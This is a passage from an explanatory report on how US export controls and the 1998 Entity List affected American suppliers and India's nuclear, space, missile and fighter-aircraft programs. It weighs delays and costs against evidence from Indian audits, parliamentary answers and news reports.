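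The U.S. International Trade Commission heard the same from companies. TTI, a distributor of electronic components, reported that it was losing $1 million a year in sales of resistors, capacitors and connectors to Bharat Electronics. Bharat could get the same parts from Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom or Korea. Sector Microwave Industries, which makes equipment for satellites and ground stations, had lost several contracts to European competitors. Majak agreed that Indian buyers had already begun turning to suppliers in other countries.

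In the agency's trade model, cutting off 73% of American electrical and electronic exports to India raised other countries' exports of these goods to India by 21%. India's total imports of them fell by only 2.7%, and their price rose by about 4%. For iron and steel, the United States lost almost all its sales to India, and India's total imports fell by 3.2%. These results depend partly on the model's assumption that goods from different countries can broadly replace each other. That is reasonable for steel bars or connectors, but less so when a laboratory needs a replacement part for an American instrument, because only one company may make that part.

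Space equipment was also hard to replace. Hughes Electron Dynamics was the only American maker of a type of amplifier tube used in communications satellites, and one of three in the world. Commerce refused it a license to sell amplifiers to a listed Indian agency. The agency could still try the other two makers, but it had far less choice than a buyer of resistors.

### What it cost American suppliers

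The cost to American suppliers was small nationally but sometimes serious for individual companies. Staff of the U.S. International Trade Commission telephoned 269 companies and trade associations in May and June 1999. Of these, 166 did not respond, 35 declined to take part, and 25 reported no effect. The remaining 43 had felt some effect from the sanctions or expected one if Congress let the waivers lapse.

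The staff acknowledged that the survey was not a random sample. They had contacted companies in industries whose exports had fallen, and some that had been refused licenses. This should have made harm easier to find, so the number affected is not high. But companies that had given up on India may have had little reason to answer.

The losses that respondents blamed on refused licenses for India total about $20 million. More than half came from three makers of industrial machinery, one of which lost over $10 million in sales. Another lost $200,000, half of it in spare parts, and its customer was looking for parts in Japan. Six makers of measuring and testing equipment together lost at least $3 million and let 12 employees go. Respondents did not always know, or did not tell the staff, whether the country-wide denial or the blacklist was responsible.

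A few suppliers did lose business. Asternetics and Associates, which sells electronic components, thought after the May tests that the sanctions would not affect it, but the November rule forced it to stop much of its business with India. Frank Folmsbee of Aries Electronics, a New Jersey maker of connectors, testified that the blacklist was costing the company at least $250,000 a year, along with two or three jobs. Aries could still sell the same simple connectors to listed Indian military bodies without a license, but not to its commercial customers.

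The complaints from Asternetics and TTI also raise doubts about how well the exception for existing business protected established suppliers. TTI reported large losses even though it had supplied Bharat before, and Paul Sadler of Asternetics complained that the government had disregarded existing business relationships. Either officials applied the exception narrowly, or suppliers lost orders because they had to document each relationship and wait for a decision.

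Many companies told the staff that the sanctions had given Americans a reputation as unreliable suppliers. One maker of measuring equipment reported that some Indian firms had retaliated by refusing to buy from certain American suppliers. The US embassy in New Delhi reported that American companies were reluctant to pursue business in India because they were unsure how the sanctions might change. The staff could not put a value on these effects, and the companies had an obvious interest in persuading Congress to relax the rules. But Majak, who ran the controls, also reported that American companies' efforts to find out how Indian customers would use their products had often strained relations with those customers, and that the damage had been modest so far but would accumulate.

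## Did the listings slow India's nuclear program?

The listings probably slowed India's nuclear program very little. India had already tested its weapons when the November 1998 rule came out, and it made most of what the program needed at home. Parts of the program later fell years behind schedule, but most of those delays came from poor planning in India, and much of the rest happened because foreign suppliers were already refusing to sell India uranium before the listings. There is a stronger case that restrictions hurt Indian physicists who did no weapons work, though mostly through visa and travel bans that came before the blacklist.

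### What India could already make

To make plutonium for weapons, a country needs a reactor that turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium and a reprocessing plant that separates the plutonium from the spent fuel. India had both by 1964 and had not accepted international inspections at either, as the Indian analyst P. R. Chari recounts in *Reassessing Nuclear South Asia* (Swords and Ploughshares, 2010). After India's 1974 nuclear test, Canada cancelled its help with two power reactors in Rajasthan, and American fuel for the Tarapur power station became uncertain. The main nuclear exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export controls.

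In a talk in Bangalore, *Technology denials, their future, and 'dual-use'* (Siddhartha 1999), DRDO official V. Siddhartha compared India's projects with the suppliers' rules. His timeline is roughly as follows.

| What India did | What the suppliers did |
|---|---|
| From 1975, built heavy-water plants with French and West German equipment | 1978: added heavy-water production equipment to their control list |
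| 1977, opened a reprocessing plant at Tarapur; in the 1980s, expanded it and built another at Kalpakkam | 1990: added reprocessing equipment |
| By 1990–91, could enrich uranium | 1992: restricted civilian goods with nuclear uses |
| Early 1990s, revived talks with Russia about reactors at Kudankulam | 1993: limited nuclear sales to countries that opened all their nuclear plants to inspection |

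In the first three rows, the rule came after India had bought the equipment or built the plant. The Entity List came later still.

By 1998 the Department of Atomic Energy was mining its own uranium, making reactor fuel in Hyderabad and producing its own heavy water. It still depended on other countries for Tarapur's enriched fuel and for large reactors like those at Kudankulam. BARC and the Indira Gandhi Centre also bought instruments, computers and spare parts abroad. The Commerce Department's Entity List affected only the instruments, computers and spare parts, because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses exports of reactors and their fuel.

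### Warheads and plutonium

BARC stayed on the list until 2025, and India's arsenal grew throughout that time. Kristensen and Norris (2012), in *New Nuclear Notebook*, estimated that India had 80–100 warheads. Their organization, the Federation of American Scientists (2024), later put the number at about 172. In September 2026 it estimated that India might have as many as 190, according to The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal* (2026).

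Analysts outside India can't count its warheads directly, so they estimate them from plutonium stocks. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks the world's arsenals, puts India's weapon-grade stock at about 730 kg, plus or minus 170 kg, and lists production as continuing. At about 4 kg per warhead, that is enough for roughly 140 to 225 warheads. The midpoint is about 182, so an arsenal of 190 would use roughly all the weapon-grade plutonium India has made. Plutonium supply therefore matters a great deal, although the Federation's analysts also doubt that India would build many more warheads than its missiles and aircraft could carry.

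India's weapon-grade plutonium came from two reactors at BARC, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries*. CIRUS had a thermal power of 40 megawatts, and Dhruva, which has run since 1985, has 100. India shut CIRUS down in 2010, as it had promised under its civil nuclear agreement with the United States. That negotiated agreement thus closed more than a quarter of India's capacity to make weapon-grade plutonium, while there is no sign that the blacklist closed any of it.

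India also has a much larger stock of plutonium, about 11 tonnes by SIPRI's estimate. It separated this plutonium from the spent fuel of its power reactors, keeps it outside international inspection, and plans to use it in breeder reactors. The stock would probably be larger if the reprocessing plants at Tarapur and Kalpakkam had worked better. The Carnegie Endowment (2016), a Washington think tank, cited the plants' poor record as a reason not to count India's unseparated plutonium as available for weapons. Difficulty in buying foreign equipment may have contributed to that record, but the suppliers had restricted reprocessing equipment since 1990, eight years before the November rule.

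Warhead counts don't measure warhead quality. India said that one of its 1998 devices was a hydrogen bomb, but Chari notes a dispute over whether it was a boosted fission bomb. The Congressional Research Service reported that experts disagreed about whether the tests had given India enough data. India then stopped testing, so its designers had to rely more on calculation, while Commerce applied a presumption of denial to computer sales to BARC. If the listings hurt weapons work at all, warhead design is a likely area, but this is a guess because India does not publish its designs.

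### Power reactors and the breeder

India's power program was badly behind schedule before the listings. In 1984 the Department of Atomic Energy aimed to have 10,000 megawatts of heavy-water reactors by 2000. In 1995, after years of funding cuts, it moved the date to 2020. In April 2026 India had 24 reactors of all types, with a total capacity of almost 9,000 megawatts, according to *India's first fast-breeder nuclear reactor achieves criticality* (Physics World, 2026).

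India kept building reactors after 1998. Between 1999 and 2002 the department sought approval for four new heavy-water reactors, two at Kaiga and two in Rajasthan. The capacity of India's heavy-water fleet rose from 2,400 megawatts in 2002 to 3,580 in 2007. The newest reactor, a 700-megawatt unit in Rajasthan, started its first chain reaction on November 30, 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *First criticality for Indian plant* (2026). IANS's *Unit-8 of Rajasthan Atomic Power Plant achieves first criticality* (2026), a news agency report, describes the design as indigenous.

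The longest delay is to the prototype fast breeder reactor at Kalpakkam, home of the Indira Gandhi Centre. A breeder makes more fuel than it uses. Construction began in 2004 and the reactor was due to operate in 2010, but it did not sustain a chain reaction until April 2026. The cost rose from 34.9 billion rupees to 81.8 billion, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor reaches criticality* (2026). The plant that will reprocess its fuel has been delayed from 2014 to December 2029.

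The Indira Gandhi Centre was on the Entity List for that whole period, until 2025. But construction began four years after Commerce had started presuming approval for ordinary goods, and all the main suppliers, not just the United States, restricted sensitive goods. The fuel came from India's own plutonium, so the ban on uranium sales did not delay the reactor. Down To Earth's *One step closer*, an article in an Indian environmental magazine, mentions redesigns and technical changes. The panel points out that breeders in other countries have also run late and over budget. Trouble buying parts may have added to the delay of more than 15 years, but a license requirement with a presumption of approval seems unlikely to explain much of it.

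### The uranium shortage

The strongest case for blaming foreign restrictions is the fuel shortage of the 2000s. Heavy-water reactors burn natural uranium, and after 2003 India did not have enough of it. These reactors ran at 80% of their capacity in 2002–03 and at 50% in 2007–08, according to *Management of fuel for Pressurised Heavy Water Reactors* (2008), a report by the state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General of India. Their total capacity grew by about half over that period, but they produced 14% less electricity. The auditor valued the lost electricity at nearly 60 billion rupees.

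The Entity List did almost nothing to slow India's nuclear program. It did not govern sales of uranium, even from the United States. From 1998 it included India's uranium mines, so an American company would have had trouble selling them machinery. But the mines came off the list in October 2001, and the state mining company did not start enlarging its only working mill until September 2006.

That mill, at Jaduguda in eastern India, was one of the main bottlenecks. A mill crushes ore and extracts the uranium. *Fuel crisis* (2009), an account of the audit in the Indian magazine Frontline, reports that four mines could dig 855,000 tonnes of ore a year but the mill could process only 627,000. By March 2007 more than 93,000 tonnes of ore were waiting. A fifth mine had been ready to produce since October 2006 but stood idle because no mill could take its ore. The auditors wrote that the department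 could have fixed the mismatch without depending on anything external.

New mines were late too. Geologists finished exploring a better deposit at Domiasiat, in the northeast, in 1992. The mining company then took 12 years to prepare a detailed project report and sent the environment ministry incomplete applications, while some local people opposed the mine. Tight funding in the 1990s had closed another mine, at Bagjata. It takes 10 to 15 years from the start of exploration to get uranium to a reactor, so most of the decisions behind a shortage in 2003 were made before the nuclear tests.

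A committee within the department warned in August 2000 that uranium might run short from 2003–04. The auditors complained that officials still asked the cabinet to approve the new reactors without adequately disclosing the shortage. The department replied that its uranium stocks had been satisfactory until 2000, and that it had chosen to keep building reactors so that its engineers and suppliers would not lose their skills. That aim was reasonable, but the decision left India with new reactors that it could not fully fuel.

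The auditors said India had enough uranium in the ground, but this was only partly true of the 10,000 megawatts it planned, which would need about 101,600 tonnes of uranium oxide over 40 years. Indian geologists had found about 107,000 tonnes, of which only 71,000 were economically viable. That was still enough for roughly twice the reactors India had in 2007, so the shortage at the time came from a lack of mines and mills.

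The suppliers' rule of 1993 made India's uranium shortage much worse. A country whose mines fall behind can usually import uranium, but India could not buy from the main exporters because it kept some of its plants closed to inspectors. Imports could have made up for India's planning failures, though better planning would also have greatly reduced the rule's effect. The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India in 2008, and Indian reactors now run on both domestic and imported uranium.

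In 2007 Anil Kakodkar, then the department's head, told staff that the mismatch would not have arisen if the department had pursued its mining projects in the spirit in which its founder, Homi Bhabha, had started work at Jaduguda. His statement carries some weight because the department had good reason to blame foreign embargoes instead, whereas auditors look for faults in the offices they audit.

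The heavy water plants stayed on the Entity List in 2001, when the mines came off, yet the auditors found that the department had stockpiled enough heavy water for its planned reactors up to 2020. This suggests that the listing did not seriously constrain production, though it doesn't prove that the listing was harmless, because India had been building those plants since the 1970s.

### Physicists without weapons

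The restrictions on scientists began within weeks of the tests. In June 1998 Argonne National Laboratory ended the contract of S. Muhammad Yusuf, a BARC physicist who was using neutrons to study magnetism in thin films. According to Physics Today, he was the only one of about 50 Indian nationals at the laboratory to lose his place. In July two graduate students from the Tata Institute left Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory, where they had been working on the DZero detector. The United States also refused a visa to R. Chidambaram, the chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, who wanted to attend a crystallography meeting. Rediff's *US scientists protests against denial of visa to Chidambaram* reported that the American Physical Society protested. Down To Earth's *Brain (un)drain* reported that seven Indian scientists had been told to leave the country, and cited a leaked government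 memorandum under which 75 more might have to go.

The restrictions also applied to Americans. When the Tata Institute hosted a conference on particle colliders in January 1999, the US Department of Energy refused travel requests from eight scientists at its laboratories. Another 23 American university researchers were free to go. Physics Today's *Physicists Pursue Dialogue on Security and Arms Control on Indian Subcontinent* (1999) also reports that NASA had refused travel to India and was not accepting new visits by Indian nationals, and that US consulates had denied visas to some students from the affected institutions.

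Almost none of this came from the Entity List, which does not cover visas. The State Department imposed its ban on collaboration in early summer, months before Commerce listed the Tata Institute. The listing itself added 16 months of license requirements on American equipment for the institute.

Paul Grannis, who had led the DZero experiment for 13 years, described in a Washington speech how the ban hurt the American side (Grannis 1999, *Ban on Indian Scientists Harms USA Too*). The Tata Institute had built about $500,000 worth of detectors for DZero and shipped them despite the ban, but its physicists could not come to install them, so American scientists had to do the extra work. BARC physicists likewise sent equipment to an experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, then seemed to gradually withdraw from it. The ban also affected a physicist from Panjab University, whom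 it did not target. The US embassy held up his visa for several months because his experiment included the Tata Institute.

Grannis asked the State Department to exempt the institute, which did no weapons research and published its results. In June 1999 an official replied that the government had looked carefully and that the institute "clearly" belonged on its list. Nine months later the Commerce Department removed the institute from the Entity List.

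Grannis had an obvious interest in getting his collaborators back, but the main facts of his account match the reports in Physics Today. One of his arguments is also hard to answer. The ban could move the Indian physicists' work out of Illinois, but it could not keep them from learning particle physics, because they were already working with Americans on experiments for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva.

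### Did denial build self-reliance?

Many Indian officials say foreign restrictions made India stronger. T. Lazar Mathew, who ran a DRDO biomedical laboratory, said the answer to sanctions was to "work harder and come out with our own technology", according to Outlook's *Swerving Off The Superhighway*. Siddhartha argued that Indian programs had "leveraged" the suppliers' controls. The atomic energy establishment implies something similar. When the breeder started up, the Press Information Bureau's factsheet *A New Chapter in India's Nuclear Journey* (2026) presented it as indigenously designed and built.

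These officials also had something to gain from this story. The DRDO exists to develop at home what India cannot or will not buy, so foreign refusals to sell help justify its budget. Siddhartha used the talk to call for an Indian military presence in space, and described the export-control groups as a club of almost entirely white countries that feared the rest of the world. The Department of Atomic Energy looks better if its breeder reactor is described as indigenous rather than late.

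The story is partly true, since India now builds its own 700-megawatt reactors and might not have done so if Canada had kept helping. But Siddhartha's own timeline doesn't quite support him, because India built its heavy-water plants with French and West German equipment before the suppliers stopped selling it. Uranium fits the argument even less well. Suppliers refused to sell India uranium for 15 years, which should have been a strong reason to open mines, but the department neglected its mining projects. Denial gives a country a reason to build things itself, but whether it does so depends on money and management.

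Siddhartha's main claim was that technology denials could delay India but not stop it. The Americans were not aiming for much more than delay. An official of the Bureau of Export Administration, whom Siddhartha quoted, described export controls as a way to "retard our adversaries' progress". Since both sides agreed that the controls could cause a delay, the question is how long it was.

The harshest rules on sales to BARC lasted 16 months, which allows a rough limit on how much the listing slowed the weapons program. Going by the estimates for 2012 and 2024, India has added about seven warheads a year. If the listing had stopped all weapons production for those 16 months, India would now have about nine fewer warheads. That assumption is absurdly strong, since Dhruva had been running on Indian uranium since 1985. Even a delay of that size would not show up in the figures, because the margin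 of error in the plutonium estimate is equivalent to about 40 warheads in either direction.

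## What did they do to India's space and missile laboratories?

The Entity List did not cause the two losses that dominate Indian accounts of American technology denial. In 1993 Russia withdrew a promise to teach India how to make an advanced rocket engine because of US missile-technology sanctions and an American offer to Russia. In May 1998, six months before the Commerce Department published its list, the United States revoked arms-export licenses, and an American company had to stop helping with the flight controls of an Indian fighter. The listing did cause smaller losses, and the best documented of them affected a civilian transport aircraft.

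### Why Commerce listed a civilian space agency

With some changes, a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can carry a warhead to another country. Both need powerful motors, stages that separate cleanly, instruments that track the rocket's own movement, and light materials that withstand heat. A long-range missile also needs a casing to protect the warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. The ISRO sites that the Bureau of Export Administration named in 1998 closely matched these shared needs. They included a center for liquid-fuel engines, a plant for ammonium perchlorate (an ingredient of solid rocket fuel), a unit for guidance instruments, and a workshop for machining beryllium that ISRO shared with the Department of Atomic Energy.

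India's history supported the suspicion. In 1980 ISRO launched a satellite into orbit on its SLV-3 rocket, and the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency discussed the spread of "dual-use missile technology" in its report for that year. A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, who had led the SLV-3 project, then moved to the DRDO to run its missile program. According to Siddhartha, Kalam disclosed in a lecture in August 1990 that the SLV-3 was the basis of the Agni, India's first long-range ballistic missile.

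The Washington Post's *Made in America* (1998), which called for a broad ban on high-technology sales, traced Indian missile technology back to the United States. It reported that Kalam had trained there and that the US government had supplied design data on its Scout space rocket. It described the first stages of the Scout and the Agni as identical. *Delayed Technology Transfer to Developing Countries in Strategic Sectors*, by Prasad, Jishnu and Girish Kumar, is hostile to the export controls but agrees that ISRO modeled the SLV-3 on the Scout, adding that the Scout's details were public.

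Commerce may have overstated the links in one entry. It listed the Interim Test Range at Balasore, where the DRDO tests missiles, as an ISRO site, and gave "Meteorological Rocket Station" as another name for it. Either officials thought ISRO ran the missile range or they confused it with a weather-rocket station nearby.

The Indian government replied that its space program was peaceful. In February 1993 a minister told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, that the Russian engine had no military applications and that India would use it only to launch satellites for weather forecasting, telecommunications and surveys of natural resources, according to the Lok Sabha's *Cryogenic Rocket Engines from Russia* (1993). This was convincing for that engine, because it burns liquid hydrogen and crews need days to fuel and prepare such a rocket, while an army wants missiles that it can fire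 at short notice. The argument that the program was peaceful was weak for solid-fuel motors, because the Agni missile already used one from the space program.

### The Russian engine

ISRO wanted the engine to launch its own two-tonne communications satellites, which orbit 36,000 km up. Hydrogen burned with oxygen leaves an engine at about 4.55 km per second, compared with 3.42 km per second for the liquid fuel in ISRO's existing rocket, according to The Wire's *Why ISRO's New Engine and Mk III Rocket Are Reasons to Forget*. A faster exhaust gives more push from each kilogram of fuel. But engineers have to keep the hydrogen at −253°C, and the pumps that feed it into the engine turn at about 40,000 revolutions per minute, according to ISRO's *Indigenous Cryogenic Engine and Stage*. Engineers call these engines cryogenic because of the cold.

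India had missed earlier chances to get a hydrogen engine. Frontline recounts that a small ISRO team began work in 1971 on an engine that burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, a step toward a hydrogen engine, but ISRO closed the project a few years later. In the mid-1970s a French company offered its hydrogen engine technology for 10 million rupees, and ISRO declined because it wanted its engineers to concentrate on another engine. When ISRO went back to France about a decade later, the price had risen to 10 billion rupees, and the Indian finance ministry refused to pay. Japan would not sell, and talks about an American engine failed.

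ISRO had tested a small engine with one tonne of thrust in 1989, and by then it had a design for a 12-tonne one. But it estimated that developing a full engine on its own would take about 15 years, and that importing the technology would cut this to six. In January 1991 it signed a contract with Glavkosmos, the Soviet Union's commercial space agency. ISRO would pay 2.35 billion rupees, then about $128 million, for two complete rocket stages and the know-how to build more in India.

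This contract conflicted with the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal arrangement that the United States and six allies set up in 1987. Members agreed to a strong presumption of denial for exports of large rockets, individual stages of such rockets, and liquid-fuel engines with a total impulse above 1.1 million newton-seconds. Total impulse is the push an engine delivers over a whole burn, and it equals the mass of propellant times the speed of the exhaust. The Soviet stage carried about 12,000 kg of propellant and had an exhaust speed of 4,550 meters per second, so its total impulse was about 55 million newton-seconds, or 50 times the limit. The guidelines covered stages as well as engines, although Prasad and colleagues argue that the engine was exempt because it was part of a stage.

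The Soviet Union was not a member of the MTCR, but a US law of November 1990 required sanctions against foreign organizations that traded in such items. S. Chandrashekhar, who worked in ISRO's launch vehicle office, later said he had warned colleagues that sanctions were inevitable and that the Soviet Union was too weak to resist American pressure. An opinion article in The Week quotes him as saying nobody at ISRO would listen.

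On May 11, 1992, the United States imposed two-year sanctions on ISRO and Glavkosmos. The sanctions banned all US-licensed exports to the two agencies, all imports from them, and US government contracts with them, according to the US State Department's *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992). The department offered to consider a waiver if the parties ended the deal. The 1992 sanctions were broader than the 1998 listing in one respect, because the Entity List does not stop Americans from buying from a listed body. They were also shorter and had a clear condition for relief.

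Russia, which had inherited the contract, held out against the sanctions for more than a year, until the United States made it a better offer. In July 1993 Russia told India that it could no longer transfer the technology. In September the United States agreed to buy $400 million of Russian goods and services for the International Space Station and to let Russia launch up to nine commercial satellites to geostationary orbit by 2000. The purchases alone were worth more than three times the Indian contract.

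India settled for a revised contract under which Russia supplied seven finished stages but no technology or training. Russia also wanted to be paid in dollars instead of rupees, and the rupee had lost much of its value since 1991. The total cost came to 4 billion rupees, according to the Lok Sabha's *Import of Cryogenic Engines* (2010).

### Twenty years to an Indian engine

In 1994 ISRO began developing its own version of the engine and planned to use the Russian stages until it was ready. It first launched its new rocket, the Geosynchronous Satellite Launch Vehicle (GSLV), with a Russian stage on April 18, 2001, about five years after the original target. The engine underperformed and left the satellite in too low an orbit. By Frontline's count, two of the first six flights with Russian stages succeeded, though the Russian equipment caused only two of the four failures.

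India's own engine first flew on April 15, 2010. A pump that supplied the hydrogen stopped less than two seconds after it started, and the rocket was lost. The engine worked on January 5, 2014, two decades after the project started and 23 years after the contract with Glavkosmos.

The 1998 listing can explain only a little of this. Commerce listed ISRO's liquid-propulsion center and its test site, and for 16 months officials presumed denial even for ordinary goods. If this had stopped all work on the engine, it would have accounted for 16 months out of 20 years. The actual delay was almost certainly much shorter, because American goods for Indian launch vehicles needed a license under the catch-all rule whether or not Commerce had listed the buyer. In September 2004 Commerce stopped requiring licenses for ordinary goods going to ISRO's listed sites, but it still required them for goods meant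 for launch vehicles, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Removal of Indian Entity and Revision in License Review Policy*.

Other causes account for much more of the delay. When Russia withdrew, ISRO lost the know-how it had paid for, and its engineers had to reproduce a difficult design. Prasad and colleagues report that one method used to make the thrust chamber, joining metal in a vacuum, took a long time to perfect. After the failure in 2010, ISRO needed almost four years to fly the engine again. ISRO had also set aside an Indian 12-tonne engine that the government approved in November 1990, two months before the Soviet contract.

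### What the listing cost ISRO

In July 1998 a minister told parliament that American sanctions would not affect any satellite or rocket due for launch in the next year. Later missions might have "only marginal" delays and extra costs, and the space department had not asked for more money. According to the Lok Sabha's *Impact of US Sanctions on Space Programme* (1998), the United States mainly sold India a few components, which ISRO bought because they were cheap. The minister added that ISRO had greatly sped up work on its own versions of critical items.

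The minister's answer is limited evidence. It came four months before the November listing, so it covers the wider sanctions but not the listing's restrictions on ordinary goods. Ministers also had a political reason to make the damage sound small. And the claim about a few components is hard to reconcile with a 1992 estimate by ISRO's chairman, U. R. Rao. He told reporters that half of ISRO's electronic components came from the United States, according to a news report that Sikh Heritage Education reposted. ISRO may have found other suppliers by 1998, since the 1992 sanctions gave it good reason to.

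The list also left out the ISRO Satellite Centre in Bangalore, ISRO's main satellite workshop. Commerce confirmed in 2004 that the center was not listed, and it is not among the 13 space bodies that the Lok Sabha's *Indian Entities on US Entity List* (2006) gives as listed in 1998. American companies could therefore still sell it ordinary parts without a license, as long as the parts were not for a rocket and ISRO's headquarters, which was listed, did not take possession of them. The Space Applications Centre in Ahmedabad, which develops the equipment that satellites carry, stayed on the list until August 2005. For nearly three years after it was listed, American companies seeking to sell it controlled electronic test equipment faced a presumption of denial.

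Some suppliers lost ISRO's business, such as the maker of satellite amplifiers that Commerce refused, but there is no sign that the listing stopped a mission. Baskaran (2000), in *The impact of export controls on indigenous technology development*, concluded that export controls had caused only small delays to India's space program, because India already had the basic skills it needed by the time the MTCR came into force. He expected controls to do much more damage to a country just starting out. His study came out less than two years after the listing, so it could not have measured effects that took longer to appear.

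ISRO also kept foreign customers. In May 1999, six months after Commerce listed the Sriharikota launch site, ISRO launched a German satellite and a South Korean one from there. American satellites needed US approval because shipping one to India for launch is an export. In December 2005 the two governments were still discussing an agreement on commercial launches, according to the Lok Sabha's *Agreements on Commercial Space Launches* (2005). They never completed it, and American companies used one-time waivers to put 115 satellites on Indian rockets between September 2015 and February 2017. ISRO was off the Entity List by then, so its listing was not the reason these companies needed waivers.

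### The Agni missiles

The Agni first flew in 1989. In April 1999, five months after the listing, the DRDO tested a longer-range version, Agni-II. Siddhartha noted that Indian officials had feared Commerce would add names to the list in response, but it did not. India first tested the Agni-V, which has a range of more than 5,000 km, in April 2012.

The most serious American exports to India's missile program came before the blacklisting. The Washington Post reported that on the day Clinton announced the sanctions, Viewlogic, a Massachusetts company, shipped circuit-board design software to Bharat Dynamics, which assembles the Agni missile. The Commerce Department had approved the sale. IBM had installed a supercomputer at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore in 1994 and upgraded it twice in 1997, apparently without the required license. IBM said it had no indication that anyone had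 used the machine for anything but university research.

The November rule closed the first of these channels by listing Bharat Dynamics, but it closed only part of the second. At the institute, it listed the aerospace engineering department and the space technology cell but not the supercomputing center that housed IBM's machine. The institute also kept its computers.

The Washington Post article argued that a broad ban would cut a "technological lifeline" to India's missiles, but its evidence suggests otherwise. It traced the Agni's first stage to the Scout, its second stage to a Russian anti-aircraft missile and its guidance to help from Germany's space agency. India had acquired all of this technology before 1989, so a ban in 1998 could not remove it. The ban might have made later missiles less accurate by denying India American software and electronics, but outsiders know too little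 about the missiles' accuracy to test this.

### The light combat aircraft

The light combat aircraft, later named Tejas, was the DRDO's most ambitious conventional project. The government approved it in 1983, and the air force expected to receive it by 1994. Lockheed Martin joined in 1993 to help a DRDO laboratory develop the flight control system, the computers and software that keep the aircraft stable.

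On May 13, 1998, the State Department revoked every license for exporting arms and military services to India (US State Department, *Revocation of Munitions Exports Licenses and Other Approvals for India*, 1998), as the Glenn Amendment required. The order covered technical help as well as equipment and applied to every buyer in India, so the DRDO would have lost Lockheed's help even if the Commerce Department had never published a list.

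Outlook's *Air Borne Infection* reported that the Indian engineers at Lockheed's site in Binghamton, New York, had to leave at once. About 75% of the work was done, Flight International reported, and Lockheed expected the Indians to need more than a year to check the remaining software alone. The American authorities also kept two flight control computers that Lockheed had built. The journalist Howard Gethin reported in 1999 that Lockheed thought the Indians had made ten more at home.

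The loss of engines mattered less at first because General Electric had already delivered 11 F404s, by Outlook's count, and the early prototypes used them. *Sanctions Not To Affect LCA, Arjun Projects* (Ahmed, May 14, 1998) quoted officials who expected the aircraft to escape the sanctions because India already had the technology. They were right about the prototypes' engines, but the sanctions did affect the flight controls.

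The aircraft first flew on January 4, 2001, about two years later than the defense ministry had planned. That November the defense minister told parliament that the sanctions had had no serious impact "other than time delay", according to the Press Information Bureau's *Impact of Lifting US Sanctions on LCA Project* (2001). He expected final clearance for air force service by the end of 2008, but even initial clearance came only in December 2013, 19 years after the original delivery date. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee blamed this mainly on changes in weapon requirements, late work by the organizations involved, and the lack of an Indian engine. The arms ban probably accounts for about one or two of the 19 years, and some of that may have been the project's usual slippage, since the aircraft had left the factory in 1995 and still had not flown when the tests took place.

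The Lok Sabha's *Projects Delayed Due to Imposition of Sanctions* (2004) names three other defense projects that the government said sanctions had delayed: an electronic warfare program, an infantry combat vehicle and the Kaveri jet engine, which India was developing for the same fighter. The minister did not distinguish the effects of the arms ban from those of the listing or say how long any project was delayed. IDSA's *Delay in military development projects* shows that the DRDO originally planned to finish the Kaveri in December 1996, so the engine was already 17 months late when India tested its bombs.

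Commerce listed the laboratories behind the fighter and the Kaveri in November 1998, which cut off ordinary American goods that the arms ban did not cover. The government's answers to parliament do not identify any specific harm to those laboratories from the listing, but they do for the National Aerospace Laboratory in Bangalore, a listed civilian body that was developing a small transport aircraft. In July 2002 a minister told parliament that the United States had refused licenses for some of the aircraft's parts because the laboratory was on the Entity List. Engineers found British and other European suppliers, but the change raised costs and delayed the project, according to the Lok Sabha's *Technology Sanctions Imposed by U.S* (2002). The minister said this was the only science ministry project that US technology sanctions had affected. His answer was partly out of date, because the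 laboratory had come off the list in October 2001.

### What India built and what it bought

The replacements give only mixed support to the claim that denial made India self-reliant.

| What India lost | US measure responsible | What India used instead |
|---|---|---|
| Know-how for the Russian rocket engine | 1992 sanctions and 1993 offer to Russia | Seven Russian-built stages, then its own engine from 2014 |
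| Lockheed's help with flight controls | Arms-export ban, May 1998 | Its own engineers, who finished the system |
| American engines for naval helicopters | Embargo, May 1998 | French engines, already flying in three of four prototypes |
| Parts for the transport aircraft | Entity List | British and other European parts |

The flight controls are the strongest example supporting the claim. Indian engineers finished the system without Lockheed, and Shukla called the result world class in *US puts Lockheed off Tejas flight path*. But the engineers had already worked alongside Lockheed for five years, and only about a quarter of the job was left.

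The rocket engine is a weaker case. ISRO built its first cryogenic engine to replace the Russian one in the same rocket, and The Wire describes it as a Russian technology with some differences. ISRO's next cryogenic engine, which first flew in June 2017, was fully Indian and had a simpler design. India might have reached that point sooner if it had learned from the Russians or continued with its own 12-tonne engine in 1990. The Russian withdrawal forced ISRO to master the technology, but it also left ISRO dependent on foreign rockets for many years to launch its heavier satellites.

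India bought helicopters and transport aircraft from Europe, where France had imposed no sanctions. It also turned to Israel. Early Tejas fighters carried an Israeli jamming pod because the Indian defensive system was late, according to Defense Industry Daily's *LCA Tejas*. But Israel was not always free to sell. Around 2000 India was interested in Israel's Arrow-II missile-defense system, which the United States had helped to develop, but Prasad and colleagues report that India did not get it because of the MTCR.

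The Kaveri engine is the clearest counterexample. Losing access to American fighter engines gave India a strong reason to finish its own. But the project's cost rose from 3.8 billion rupees to 28.4 billion without producing an engine for the fighter, according to The Pioneer's *29 yrs on indigenous Kaveri yet to take wing*. The defense ministry told a parliamentary committee that the 1998 sanctions had delayed both imports and the development of substitutes. Being denied imports seems to have helped India finish technologies it could nearly build already, but to have done little for the rest. This fits Baskaran's view that the effect of export controls depends on how advanced a country's technology is when they begin.

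American suppliers lost business even after the restrictions ended. The US State Department returned to judging arms exports to India case by case in June 2003 (*Export of Defense Articles and Defense Services to India and Pakistan*, 2003). In 2009 Boeing was the favorite to advise on the air force's Tejas fighter, but it did not get US government clearance in time, and the work went to the European company EADS. Lockheed was about to lose a similar contract for the naval version for the same reason.

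But India never replaced the American engine. In 2021 the defense ministry ordered 83 improved Tejas fighters, all powered by the F404. Asianet Newsable's *Ministry of Defence to impose penalty on HAL* reported in 2026 that the air force had received none of them, more than two years after deliveries were due to begin, mainly because General Electric was late with the engines.

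## What did they do to Pakistan's nuclear and missile programs?

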